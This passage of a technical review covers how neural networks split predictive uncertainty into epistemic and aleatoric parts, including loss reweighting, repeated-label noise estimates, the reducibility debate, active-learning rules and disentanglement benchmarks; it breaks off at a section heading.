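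The cause is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mean, which is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$. Early in training, the network fits some parts of the wave and draws a nearly flat line through the rest. Where the line is flat, the squared residual averages about 0.08 over a whole wave, and the predicted noise variance rises to match. Where the fit is good, the predicted variance falls towards 0.0001. An error of the same size then produces a gradient about 800 times smaller in the badly fitted part than in the well-fitted part. The outcomes in the badly fitted part also lie on both sides of the flat line, so their gradients largely cancel.

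As the well-fitted parts improve, their weight grows further. Seitzer and colleagues calculate that this weighting is equivalent to sampling training points unevenly, and that the chance of picking a point from the badly fitted part fell to about a hundredth of its value under even sampling.

Kendall and Gal regard the same weighting as an advantage because it reduces the influence of wrong labels. Whether it helps depends on why the residuals are large. In a task that involved predicting a sliding object's motion, Seitzer and colleagues found that the points to which the network had assigned high noise were the most important, because they recorded physical interactions.

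Their remedy multiplies each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient for the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/\sigma^{2-2\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and $\beta = 1$ trains the mean as squared error would. For the wave, $\beta = 0.5$ reduces the 800-fold difference in influence to about 28-fold.

The straight line shows both what this remedy changes and what it leaves alone. Suppose that the mean is still a line but the noise variance can now vary freely with $x$. With unlimited data, the results at $x = 1$, where the true mean is 1 and the true noise variance is 0.01, are:

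| Training | Height of the line | Error at $x = 1$ | Learned noise variance at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.099 |
| Varying noise, $\beta = 0$ | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Varying noise, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Varying noise, $\beta = 1$ | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

With the original loss, the line moves down to fit the flat middle of the parabola, and its errors at the steep ends count as noise. Raising $\beta$ brings the line back up, but the estimated noise variance at $x = 1$ is still 45 times too large. Jiménez and colleagues point out that such changes may improve the mean, but that any remaining error still ends up in the noise estimate.

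For the sliding object, $\beta = 0.5$ reduced the typical prediction error from 0.0192 to 0.0064. When Seitzer and colleagues estimated distances in photographs of rooms, the error fell only from 0.385 to 0.379, and the log-likelihood, which also measures how well the network predicts the noise, worsened from −4.52 to −7.50. They recommend $\beta = 0.5$ as a starting point but say the right value depends on the task.

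### Training the noise separately

Yi and Bessa avoid joint training by using separate networks for the mean and the noise:

1. Train a network with squared error to predict only the mean.
2. Hold the mean fixed and train another network to predict the squared residuals.
3. Hold this noise estimate fixed and sample the weights of a Bayesian network, which gives a new mean and the epistemic term.

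Steps 2 and 3 can then be repeated with the new mean, and two rounds were found to be enough. This procedure also avoids counting the epistemic term twice, because the noise network learns from the residuals of the averaged prediction rather than those of each weight sample.

Step 2 relies on the fact that the squared residual follows a Gamma distribution if the noise is normal and the mean is correct. The noise network outputs the distribution's shape $\alpha$ and rate $\lambda$, and the distribution's mean, $\alpha/\lambda$, is the noise variance. With $\alpha$ fixed at 1/2, the Gamma loss differs from the normal loss only by a constant. Letting $\alpha$ vary makes training more stable, but the best value of $\alpha/\lambda$ is still the mean squared residual, which includes any model error.

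Yi and Bessa tested this by simulating how a material responds to changing deformation, repeating each test simulation 100 times to find the true noise. They scored the predictions by a distance that combines the error in the mean with the error in the noise's standard deviation. With 50 training sequences, using the Gamma loss in step 2 gave a distance of 0.021, compared with 0.043 for the loss of Seitzer and colleagues. With 1,000 sequences, the distances were 0.0067 and 0.0104. Part of this gain came from better predictions of the mean. With 50 sequences, the Gamma loss reduced the mean's relative error from 24.7% to 15.1%.

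On a dataset of face photographs with several labels each, the same kind of distance was 20.4 with joint training and 13.5 with the full procedure. However, the full procedure's 95% intervals covered only 55% of the test values. On images unlike the training data, both the epistemic and the aleatoric term rose, although only the epistemic term should have. On the material simulations, two rounds took 378 seconds, while joint training with the same sampler took about 100.

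The method needs no extra training labels, but it can't correct a model that can't fit the mean. Step 3 still gives less weight to points with high predicted noise. For the straight line with a freely varying noise variance, one round would lower the line from 0.33 to about 0.30, and further rounds would bring it towards 0.15, as joint training does.

*Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving each kind of uncertainty its own training target. Its text classifier has a fixed language encoder, followed by separate sets of weights for the prediction, the epistemic score and the aleatoric score. The aleatoric weights learn to predict how much human annotators disagree. If three of five annotators call a statement positive and two choose "unknown", the target is the entropy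 of that split, 0.67 nats. The epistemic weights learn to predict the size of the classifier's errors.

On five datasets, the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric scores was 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods such as dropout and ensembles. Part of this difference came from a penalty that directly discourages correlation. When Mukherjee and colleagues left the penalty out, the correlation was 0.12 to 0.23 in 24 runs on one of the datasets, and the aleatoric score failed to track the annotators' disagreement on another, which has many emotion labels.

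The researchers acknowledge that low correlation doesn't prove that each score measures the right thing. The aleatoric score has a sound target wherever annotators label independently. The epistemic score's target is weaker because noise also causes errors. A classifier that predicts the true probability $p$ of a positive label still has an expected absolute error of $2p(1-p)$, twice the noise variance. The two scores also don't add up to a total uncertainty, unlike the terms computed from weight samples.

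*A Framework for Variational Inference of Lightweight Bayesian Neural Networks* (Schodt, Merritt and colleagues, 2024) drops the noise output and lets the variances of the weights account for both kinds of uncertainty. This suits small networks but gives only the total uncertainty.

### Measuring noise against the best possible predictor

All of these noise estimates except the annotator entropies depend on the model's residuals. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) instead defines the noise without reference to the model. It splits the expected loss at an input into the *Bayes risk*, which is the expected loss of someone who knows the true distribution, and the *excess risk*, which is the loss the model adds. In the straight-line example, the Bayes risk under squared error is 0.01 everywhere and would stay the same if a neural network replaced the line. The line's excess risk averages 0.089.

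Li, Qiu and Shi argue in *Anchoring Aleatoric Uncertainty* that the standard epistemic and aleatoric terms both mix randomness in the data with misspecification, because they are computed only from model outputs. They split the expected loss into four parts, called model variance, model bias, optimal spread and Bayes risk, and measure aleatoric uncertainty by the gap between the best possible predictor and the observed label. This separates the model's systematic error from the noise. But nobody knows the best possible predictor for real data, and a single outcome per input is not enough to separate that predictor's error from the model's.

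Repeated outcomes can. If $y$ and $y'$ are two independent outcomes at the same input, the true mean cancels in their difference, and

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-y')^2\big] = \sigma^2$$

The estimate doesn't use a model, so model error can't affect it. One pair gives a very imprecise estimate, but 200 pairs reduce the relative standard error to 10% if the noise is normal with constant variance. In the straight-line example, 200 pairs would give about 0.010 ± 0.001, which would show that the learned value of 0.099 is far too high. The outcomes must be independent, because an error common to both measurements cancels, just as the true mean does. Anything that varies between the two measurements counts as noise, including influences that a further input would explain.

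Repeated labels also help with classification. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of 0.5 for reef on each of a large group of seafloor patches. The true probability might be 0.5 for every patch, or it might be 0.9 for half of them and 0.1 for the other half. With one label per patch, half of the labels are reef in both cases. With two independent labels per patch, the labels agree 50% of the time in the first case and 82% in the second. The average noise variance is 0.25 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

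*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* turns this idea into a formal guarantee. Its models predict a mixture of label distributions for each input, such as "0.9 or 0.1, equally likely", and the method checks and corrects these mixtures using examples with $k$ independent labels. These $k$ labels determine only the averages of the first $k$ powers of the label probability $p$, so more labels per input distinguish more mixtures. Two labels are enough to determine the average noise variance $p(1-p)$, which depends only on the averages of $p$ and $p^2$, but they do not determine the average entropy exactly.

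## Whether the epistemic part is what more data would remove

Kendall and Gal define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data". Many later papers treat "epistemic" and "reducible" as synonyms, as Robin Young documents in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. Only under strict conditions does the epistemic term forecast how much of a prediction's uncertainty more data could remove. The forecast can be poor when data are scarce, and it doesn't show which data would help.

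### Evidence from growing training sets

In 2017, Kendall and Gal supported the claim by training networks on a quarter, half and all of two datasets. Make3D has 400 training photographs with laser-measured distances, and CamVid has 367 labelled street scenes. They used Monte Carlo dropout with 50 draws and averaged each term over all pixels of the test images:

| Share of training images | Distance: epistemic variance | Distance: aleatoric variance | Street scenes: epistemic variance of scores (thousandths) | Street scenes: aleatoric entropy |
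|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 7.73 | 0.506 | 1.96 | 0.106 |
| Half | 4.38 | 0.521 | 1.66 | 0.156 |
| All | 2.78 | 0.485 | 1.36 | 0.111 |

The epistemic term fell each time the training set grew, while the aleatoric term showed no clear trend. If the epistemic term kept falling at the same rates, halving it would take about 2.6 times as much data for distances and about 14 times as much for street scenes.

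Kendall and Gal also tested the networks on indoor photographs, which neither training set contained. For the network trained on street scenes, the epistemic term rose from 10.9 with a quarter of the training data to 11.8 with all of it. For the distance network, it fell from 15.0 to 4.87. They therefore limited their claim, writing that more training data does not explain away the uncertainty about out-of-distribution inputs.

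Even when the epistemic term falls as training data are added, it can misstate how much error the data remove. Training the distance network on the full dataset instead of a quarter of it cut the root mean squared error from 5.76 to 3.87 metres, which lowers the mean squared error by about 18 square metres. The epistemic term, which should estimate the reduction from unlimited data, was only 7.73 with a quarter of the data, less than half the reduction that the full dataset achieved.

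Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, ran similar tests with dropout, ensembles, variational inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo. The epistemic term usually fell as a power of the training-set size. However, it rose when they combined dropout with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also fit well, and it stayed flat when they fine-tuned the language model Phi-2 and sampled only the adapter weights. They conclude that even large datasets typically leave too much epistemic uncertainty to ignore, whereas Kendall and Gal thought that large image datasets remove most of it.

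When there is very little data, adding more can increase the epistemic term. Fellaji and Pennerath trained ensembles of ten networks on growing parts of CIFAR-10, and the average epistemic term rose until the training set reached about a thousand images. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also found no steady decrease and proposed a modified ensemble that restores it. Such a decrease is weak evidence that an estimate is right, because a method can produce it by design. Young points out that at least one widely used method builds the decrease into its formula.

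The actual gap between a network's predictions and the truth behaves more regularly. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) measured this gap as a KL divergence on images with known label probabilities. The gap kept shrinking as a power of the training-set size even after the total loss had levelled off. In one small network, however, the gap temporarily grew between about 2,000 and 10,000 images.

### When the claim holds

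The claim follows from a short argument. Suppose unlimited data would eventually reveal the right weights $w$. The uncertainty left at an input $x$ would then be the entropy of that one network's prediction. Nobody knows yet which weights are right, so the model's best forecast of the remaining entropy is the average over its weight posterior. That average is the aleatoric term, and subtracting it from today's total leaves the epistemic term:

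$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x, D)]}_{\text{entropy today}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H[p(y \mid x, w)]\big]}_{\text{forecast for unlimited data}} = I(y; w)$$

The same argument works for the variance.

For seafloor patch A, one draw of the weights gives reef a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Whichever is right, unlimited data will reduce the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, and this drop of 0.368 equals the epistemic term. If the draws instead give 0.9 and 0.5, the total is 0.611 nats and the epistemic term is 0.102. Unlimited data will then lower the entropy by 0.286 if 0.9 is right, but raise it by 0.082 if 0.5 is right. The epistemic term is the average of these two changes, counting the rise as a negative reduction, so it equals neither.

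Such forecasts are right on average only if some setting of the weights reproduces the process that generated the data, the prior assigns sensible probabilities to the possibilities, and the posterior is exact. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the usual account, in which a learner becomes less ignorant as data accumulate, simply assumes a correctly specified model. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the data must cover the input space sufficiently.

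A linear model shows why coverage matters even when everything else is in order. If the prior and the noise are normal and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known, Rosso and colleagues give the predictive variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x, D] = \sigma^2 + x^{\top} S_N\, x, \qquad S_N = \Big(S_0^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} X^{\top} X\Big)^{-1}$$

where $S_0$ is the prior covariance of the weights and the rows of $X$ are the $N$ training inputs. The part with $S_N$ is the epistemic term, and a new data point can never increase it.

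Suppose a linear model has two weights, each with a prior variance of 1, the noise variance is 1, and every training input is $(1, 0)$. After $N$ training points, the epistemic variance for a new input of $(1, 0)$ is $1/(1+N)$, which is 0.091 for ten points and 0.001 for a thousand. For an input of $(1, 1)$, it is $1 + 1/(1+N)$. The training outcomes do not depend on the second weight, so this variance never falls below 1, even though the model is correct and the inference is exact.

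### A forecast that can be far off

With little data, the epistemic term can be a bad forecast of how much uncertainty more data would remove, even if the data cover the input of interest. Bickford Smith and colleagues show this with a model that has to learn the bias of a fair coin from tosses. Unlimited tosses would bring the predicted probability of heads to 0.5 and the entropy to 0.693 nats.

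Suppose the first toss of a fair coin lands heads. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, the model now predicts heads with a probability of 2/3. The entropy of this prediction is 0.637 nats, of which 0.137 is epistemic. The epistemic part is the expected drop in entropy from unlimited further tosses, but because the coin is fair, those tosses will raise the entropy by 0.057, an error of 0.193. After ten tosses with seven heads, the total entropy is the same, the epistemic part is 0.040 and the error is 0.096. After 1,000 tosses, the error is typically about 0.001.

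The model's inference in this example is correct. Under its prior, strongly biased coins are just as plausible as fair ones, and its forecasts would be right on average over coins drawn from that prior. But a practitioner needs to know what will happen with one particular coin or dataset.

Bickford Smith and colleagues simulated 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations from a fair coin and from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, with 50 repeats of each. With few observations, the epistemic term could be a poor forecast of how much uncertainty more data would remove, but it improved as observations accumulated. They also point to earlier experiments with small training sets, including those of Wimmer and colleagues, where assuming that all the uncertainty would disappear would have been a better forecast than the epistemic term.

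They therefore define reducible uncertainty by what would happen to the predictions:

$$\text{reducible uncertainty} = h[p_n] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[h[p_\infty]\big]$$

Here $h$ is the measure of uncertainty, $p_n$ is the prediction after $n$ data points, and $p_\infty$ is the prediction after unlimited further data. The average is over the data that a collection policy $\pi$ would actually produce. The quantity is defined only for a given loss (which fixes $h$), learning method and policy. The definition doesn't use weight samples, so it also applies to a single ordinary network.

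The choice of policy matters except under strict conditions. For instance, it should not matter if the model is well specified, the Bayesian updating is exact, and the policy samples the whole input space densely. Since nobody can collect unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating how much a limited amount of new data would reduce uncertainty. But this usually requires simulating the new data with the current model, so a poor model gives a poor estimate.

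More data can also remove errors that the epistemic term misses. The ensembles of Jiménez and colleagues smoothed over a rapidly oscillating curve, and the misfit was included in their aleatoric term as noise. With enough data, such networks could follow the curve more closely, and their aleatoric term would fall. Rosso and colleagues found that the aleatoric term fell with more data in various image tests. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves that if a model's spread is properly calibrated, it cannot also encode this kind of bias. Contrary to Jiménez and colleagues, the paper argues that such models can still be trusted locally.

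How much of the reducible loss the spread misses may depend on network size. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides this loss into a part that shows up as disagreement within an ensemble and a part that doesn't. The disagreement shrank as the models grew, but its estimated share of the reducible loss increased overall in all five model families. A smaller epistemic term can therefore be a more complete measure of the reducible loss.

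### Data that cannot help

Young uses a case like the flat epistemic variance in the linear example to argue against the definition. Young's example is the hidden coin flip from the theorem on ensembles, but without noise, so the label at input 1 is always positive for heads and negative for tails. All the training data still come from input 0, where the labels are unrelated to the flip. The model knows these rules and has to predict the label at input 1.

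Before any training, both labels are equally likely, so the total uncertainty is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Knowing the hidden flip would remove all of it, so the aleatoric term is zero and the epistemic term is 0.693. Training data provide no evidence about the flip, so the epistemic term is still 0.693 after a million examples, but a single label at input 1 reduces it to zero.

Young concludes that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the standard definition. The measure classifies all the uncertainty as epistemic, but no amount of training data reduces it. Classifying it as aleatoric instead would mean that one observation can remove uncertainty that is supposed to be irreducible.

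In the noisy version, where the labels at input 1 match the flip 90% of the time, the epistemic term starts at 0.368 nats. It falls to an average of 0.146 after one label from input 1, 0.083 after two and 0.041 after three. Labels from input 0 do not change it. If one training example in 10,000 comes from input 1, the term averages 0.35 nats after 1,000 examples, 0.21 after 10,000 and less than 0.02 after 100,000. More training data therefore reduces the term eventually, but most of the added examples do not help.

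Defenders of the definition can reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young anticipates this and answers that reducibility would then depend on which data one can collect as well as on the uncertainty itself. If any conceivable data count, calling uncertainty reducible adds nothing to calling it epistemic. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove.

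This concession matters more in practice than in theory. Kendall and Gal had already excluded out-of-distribution inputs, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman had asked what "reducible" means. But Young argues that people build the unrestricted claim into their systems, for example by collecting more data from the usual source when epistemic uncertainty is high. The chemist whose compound has an unfamiliar structure would gain little from a thousand more measurements of familiar compounds.

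Young also claims that more data of the usual kind generally increases the part of the uncertainty that such data cannot remove. In a simulation, the epistemic term rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 data points to 0.0145 with 32. However, Young counts only one unknown in this simulation as epistemic, a setting that controls how strongly a random function varies outside the training range. Uncertainty about the function itself counts as aleatoric. The total uncertainty falls on average as data arrive, but the aleatoric part falls faster than the total.

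Such an increase in the epistemic term cannot occur on average when the term covers all the weights and the inference is exact. Once the weights are fixed, new training labels add no information about the outcome. Averaged over new labels drawn from the model's own predictive distribution, the aleatoric term therefore stays the same and the total stays the same or falls, so the epistemic term must also stay the same or fall. Young's coin example does not depend on the claim about increases, because its epistemic term stays constant.

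### Measuring a missing input

Datasets can also differ in what they record about each example. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area. Some houses with the same price and floor area sell within a month and others don't, so the model treats the variation as noise. Adding the location can explain much of this variation.

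Suppose a town has ten districts, and houses of a given price and size sell within a month 90% of the time in five of them and 10% of the time in the other five. If the district is unknown, the right prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and more sales records without the district will never lower it. Knowing the district lowers the entropy to 0.325 nats, so the district provides 0.368 nats of information about the sale. A model without the district includes those 0.368 nats in its aleatoric term, and neither that term nor the epistemic one shows that a further measurement would remove them.

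Adding locations as an input raises the epistemic variance. With 100 sales records, the model without locations can estimate one probability from all of them, and its epistemic variance is about 0.0025. The model with locations has only about ten records per district, so its epistemic variance is about 0.009. Its total variance is still much lower, because its aleatoric variance is 0.09 instead of 0.25. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe this as the general pattern, in which more inputs lower the aleatoric uncertainty and raise the epistemic uncertainty because a model with more inputs needs more data.

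The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on which variables the model receives as inputs, as well as on the type of model. A practitioner who takes a high aleatoric term as proof that nothing can reduce the uncertainty may overlook the most useful measurement to add. Someone who knows the subject has to suggest what to measure, because the split contains no information about variables the model has never received.

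### Choosing which data to collect

Even a poor forecast of the long-run reduction can be useful for deciding which example to label next. Depeweg and colleagues compared two selection rules for the same kind of Bayesian neural network. One rule chose the inputs with the largest epistemic term, and the other chose those with the largest total entropy. Each program started with the existing data, then selected a batch from a pool of inputs spread evenly over the input space, retrained, and repeated this 150 times. The table gives the average log-likelihood on test data over five runs, where higher is better:

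| Task | Epistemic term | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level varies with the input | −1.79 | −1.92 |
| Outcomes follow one of two curves | −2.04 | −2.06 |
| Wet-chicken | 1.18 | 0.57 |

Wet-chicken simulates a canoeist near a waterfall who has to start again after going over the edge. The difference of 0.61 means the network trained on examples with a high epistemic term typically gave the test outcomes about 1.8 times as much probability density. The epistemic term was highest near the waterfall, where the motion is hardest to learn, rather than in the corner with the fewest data. On the two-curve task, the epistemic term and the total entropy both rose towards the sparse end of the data, so the rules chose similar inputs and performed almost equally well.

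These results support using the epistemic term instead of the total when the noise is complex. They do not show how much either rule improves on choosing inputs at random, because Depeweg and colleagues did not test random selection.

Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest why the term can work for this purpose. Under the model, mutual information is also how much the next label is expected to reduce the entropy of the weights. Researchers who use it to choose data call it BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The effect of one label is easier to forecast than the effect of unlimited data, and active learning usually chooses one label or a small batch at a time.

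After a single toss of the fair coin lands heads, the model gives heads a probability of 2/3. The epistemic term, which is the expected information about the coin's bias from the next toss, is then 0.137 nats. Since the true probability is 1/2, the next toss will provide 0.085 nats on average. This short-run forecast is therefore off by 0.051 nats, compared with 0.193 for the long-run forecast. The short-run forecast was also more accurate in the simulations, although Bickford Smith and colleagues do not claim that this always holds.

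They also examined active-learning experiments in which BALD chose better training data than total entropy did, even though total entropy gave better forecasts of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. This fits their explanation, because total entropy would have chosen the better data if long-run forecasts were what mattered. The short-run value is still only a forecast. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) describes the score as the potential information gain according to the model's own simulator.

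BALD has another weakness, which is that it values information about any of the weights, whether or not they affect the predictions someone needs. Young's corrected rule subtracts the information about the weights that a label would still provide if one already knew the outcome of interest, $y_*$. With the weights as the unknown, the value of a new label $z$ is

$$\text{value}(z) = I(w; z) - I(w; z \mid y_*)$$

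This is exactly the expected fall in the epistemic term for $y_*$. For two patches of type A, the label of one provides 0.368 nats of information about the weights, or only 0.146 nats if the label of the other is already known. The difference, 0.222 nats, is the information that one label provides about the other.

Suppose a surveyor needs a habitat map only of shallow water, but the pool of unlabelled patches also includes a deep trench. In the trench, each draw gives reef a probability of either 1 or 0, and which is right has no bearing on shallow water. A trench label would provide 0.693 nats about the weights, so BALD selects the trench. The corrected rule gives that label a value of zero, because the label would provide the same 0.693 nats if the shallow-water outcome were already known, and the two terms in the formula cancel.

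When outcomes are independent once the weights are fixed, as in these examples, Young's value equals the mutual information between the new label and the outcome of interest. Averaging this value over all the inputs where predictions are needed gives an existing rule, the expected predictive information gain. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) derives this rule, BALD and an older rule based on predictive variance from the single principle of choosing the label with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. The rules differ in the loss and the quantity of interest.

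A perfect epistemic estimate would not solve the problem of choosing data either. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on images that many people had labelled. It treated the distribution of people's answers as the truth and calculated the regret, which is how much worse the network's prediction was than the best possible one. The epistemic term estimates this regret. The paper then used the true regret to choose the training labels.

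On a collection of image datasets that included plankton and tree species, choosing labels by the true regret did slightly worse than random selection when the networks learned from the full distributions of answers, with a median difference of 0.2%. It did 4.0% worse when they learned from one label per image. On photographs of faces with guesses of the person's age, it did better than random selection, by 2.8% with full distributions and 7.5% with single labels. In both cases, using standard scores such as the entropy of the network's prediction generally led to better choices of labels than using the true regret.

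Paplhám and colleagues explain that regret measures the error at one input, while the value of a label depends on how retraining changes the predictions everywhere. Correcting a large error on a rare kind of image will barely affect the network's average performance, so a label for a common kind of image can be worth more even if the network's error there is small.

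## Tests of the split against known answers

Comparing a prediction with the measured outcome does not show whether the split was right. If a measured log S differs from the prediction by 0.6, the cause could be scatter between laboratories, gaps in the training data, or both. Repeated measurements would show how large the noise is, but few datasets contain them, and the correct epistemic term would still be unknown. That term depends on all the functions that remain plausible given the training data, but the outcomes come from only one of them.

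When the correct split is unknown, researchers test the estimated split indirectly. They check how strongly the epistemic and aleatoric terms correlate, change the training data to see which term changes, compare the terms with disagreement among human annotators, or use the epistemic term to detect unfamiliar inputs. They can also generate the outcomes themselves, which lets them compute the correct split.

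### Correlation between the two terms

If the epistemic and aleatoric terms measure different things, they should not rank all inputs in nearly the same order. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this on ImageNet with twelve methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation. Under the entropy split, the rank correlation between the two terms was 0.78 to 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. They concluded that none of the methods separates the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

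Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones, so networks have less data to learn from where the labels are noisiest. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared the networks' epistemic terms with the entropy of labels from several human annotators. The rank correlation was at most 0.45, and they attributed the rest to the formulas.

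The 0.45 figure is a doubtful limit, though. For almost every method, even the best uncertainty score had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the same label entropies, so imperfect labels may make the relation look weaker than it is. The figure could also be too high if the epistemic terms included some of the noise.

Correct epistemic and aleatoric terms can have a rank correlation of 1. Suppose a network has ten comparable measurements near every input and little other information. The correct epistemic variance is then about a tenth of the noise variance, because noisier measurements leave the mean less certain. Inputs with noise variances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 would have epistemic variances of about 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09. A low correlation doesn't prove that the split is correct, since two lists of random numbers would also have a low correlation.

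### Changing the training data

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a correlation between the two terms does not prove that the split has failed. It proposes changing one kind of uncertainty at a time. One experiment trained classifiers on 1% to 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic term. Another shuffled 0% to 100% of the labels, which should change only the aleatoric term.

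In each experiment, they correlated the average of each term with the classifier's error rate. Their *disentanglement error* is the average distance of the four correlations from their ideal values:

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\Big(|r_{\text{noise}}(A)-1| + |r_{\text{size}}(E)-1| + |r_{\text{size}}(A)| + |r_{\text{noise}}(E)|\Big)$$

Here $A$ is the aleatoric term, $E$ is the epistemic term, and the subscript indicates the experiment. A perfect split scores 0. A method that reported the total uncertainty for both terms could have four correlations of 1, which would give a score of 0.5. Two terms that responded to neither change would also score 0.5.

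De Jong and colleagues compared two ways of computing the terms on two image collections, a table of wines and recordings of brain signals. One was the entropy split. The other, *Gaussian logits*, gives each class score a predicted mean and variance before the softmax. It takes the aleatoric term from the predicted variances and the epistemic term from the spread of the means. The average errors were:

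| Source of the weight samples | Entropy split | Gaussian logits |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect (switches off single weights) | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout (a form of variational inference) | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.434 | 0.590 |

The entropy split did better with every sampling method, but most of its scores were not far below 0.5. Gaussian logits scored worse than reporting the total uncertainty as both the epistemic and the aleatoric part. Flipout had the lowest average error, although the paper calls deep ensembles the best choice.

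Each term usually responded to the change it was meant to detect, at least with the entropy split. The errors came mainly from terms also responding to the other change. On ImageNet, the epistemic term of an ensemble trained from scratch followed the size of the training set and hardly responded to label noise, with a correlation of 0.015. The ensemble's aleatoric term followed the noise, but when only the amount of data changed, it also correlated with the error rate, with a magnitude of 0.947. The overall score of 0.248 does not show this difference between the two terms. For that ensemble, a high epistemic term was good evidence of scarce data, but the level of the aleatoric term could not be attributed to the labels alone.

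The direction in which the aleatoric term wrongly responds to training set size depends on how the networks are trained. De Jong and colleagues found that the term rose on CIFAR-10 as the training set grew, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had seen it fall sharply. De Jong and colleagues trained for more passes when there were fewer images, to avoid underfitting. Long training on few images may have led the networks to memorise labels and predict too little noise, while short training leaves them unsure about everything.

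Starting from pretrained weights also raised the disentanglement error. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights had an error of 0.545, compared with 0.332 for training from scratch. The fine-tuned ensemble's epistemic term was very small, and each term responded strongly to the change meant to affect the other. Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks in their ImageNet tests, which could have contributed to the high correlations they found there.

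The label-noise experiment assumes that noise should leave the epistemic term unchanged, but whether it does depends on how that term is measured. Suppose a classifier has seen 100 labels for one kind of image and starts from a uniform prior over the probability of a positive label. If 90 labels are positive, the posterior variance of that probability is 0.0009, and the mutual information is 0.0048 nats. If only 50 are positive, the variance rises to 0.0024, but the mutual information is almost the same, at 0.0049 nats. An exact calculation would therefore nearly pass the test with the entropy split but fail it with the variance split. This may partly explain why a variance-based epistemic term on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.635 with the error rate under label noise.

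The test also works only with averages over a dataset. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a good score does not guarantee a correct split for any individual input.

### Repeated human labels

Images that many people have labelled provide a target for each term. One can compare the aleatoric term with the entropy of each image's labels, and the epistemic term with the regret, which is the model's loss minus the loss of the best possible prediction.

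Paplhám and colleagues built a benchmark on such densely labelled data. They rank inputs by each estimate and examine how expected loss and regret change with the share of inputs the network answers. A useful epistemic term should let the network decline the inputs with the greatest regret, even if other inputs have noisier labels.

These targets come from real data, but they are imperfect. Annotators who don't recognise a species of plankton may guess, and the benchmark would count their disagreement as noise even though an expert could settle the question. Regret also measures the network's actual error rather than how much could be learned from the training data, so a network can have zero regret on an unfamiliar image because its prediction happened to be good.

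Grünefeld and colleagues cite a finding by Tomov and colleagues (2025) that existing estimators for language models perform nearly at random when aleatoric uncertainty is substantial. Ambiguous questions create such uncertainty. A model that divides its probability equally between the Seine and the Loire lacks a fact if it was asked which river flows through Paris, but the same division is reasonable if it was asked to name a French river. When questions have only one right answer, total uncertainty can serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, so good results on them do not show that a method can separate the two kinds.

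### Synthetic outcomes with a known posterior

Some researchers compare an approximate method with a slower, more accurate sampler, as Grünefeld et al. and Depeweg et al. did on small problems. This comparison tests the approximation but not the prior or the likelihood.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoid this problem by generating the outcomes themselves. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, on subjects such as wine, concrete and diamonds, and replaced the outcomes in four steps:

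1. Draw a function at random from a known prior.
2. Compute its value at each training input and add normal noise with a known variance.
3. Give only the inputs and noisy outcomes to the methods under test.
4. Use the same prior to compute the *reference posterior*, the distribution over functions that remain plausible given those outcomes.

They used three priors. The first was a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which related inputs tend to have similar outputs. The second was a sum of 200 decision trees, and the third was a neural network with 50 hidden units. The noise was constant, rose steadily across the inputs, peaked in two regions or jumped at a boundary. The training data either covered the whole range of inputs or left out the outermost fifth. Combining these choices with the 13 datasets gave 312 tasks, and they repeated each task ten times.

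The reference posterior is exact for the Gaussian process prior and comes from long sampling runs for the other two. Wizgall and colleagues checked it by measuring how often its 90% intervals contained the true function. The rate was about 90% for all three priors.

#### The deployment gap

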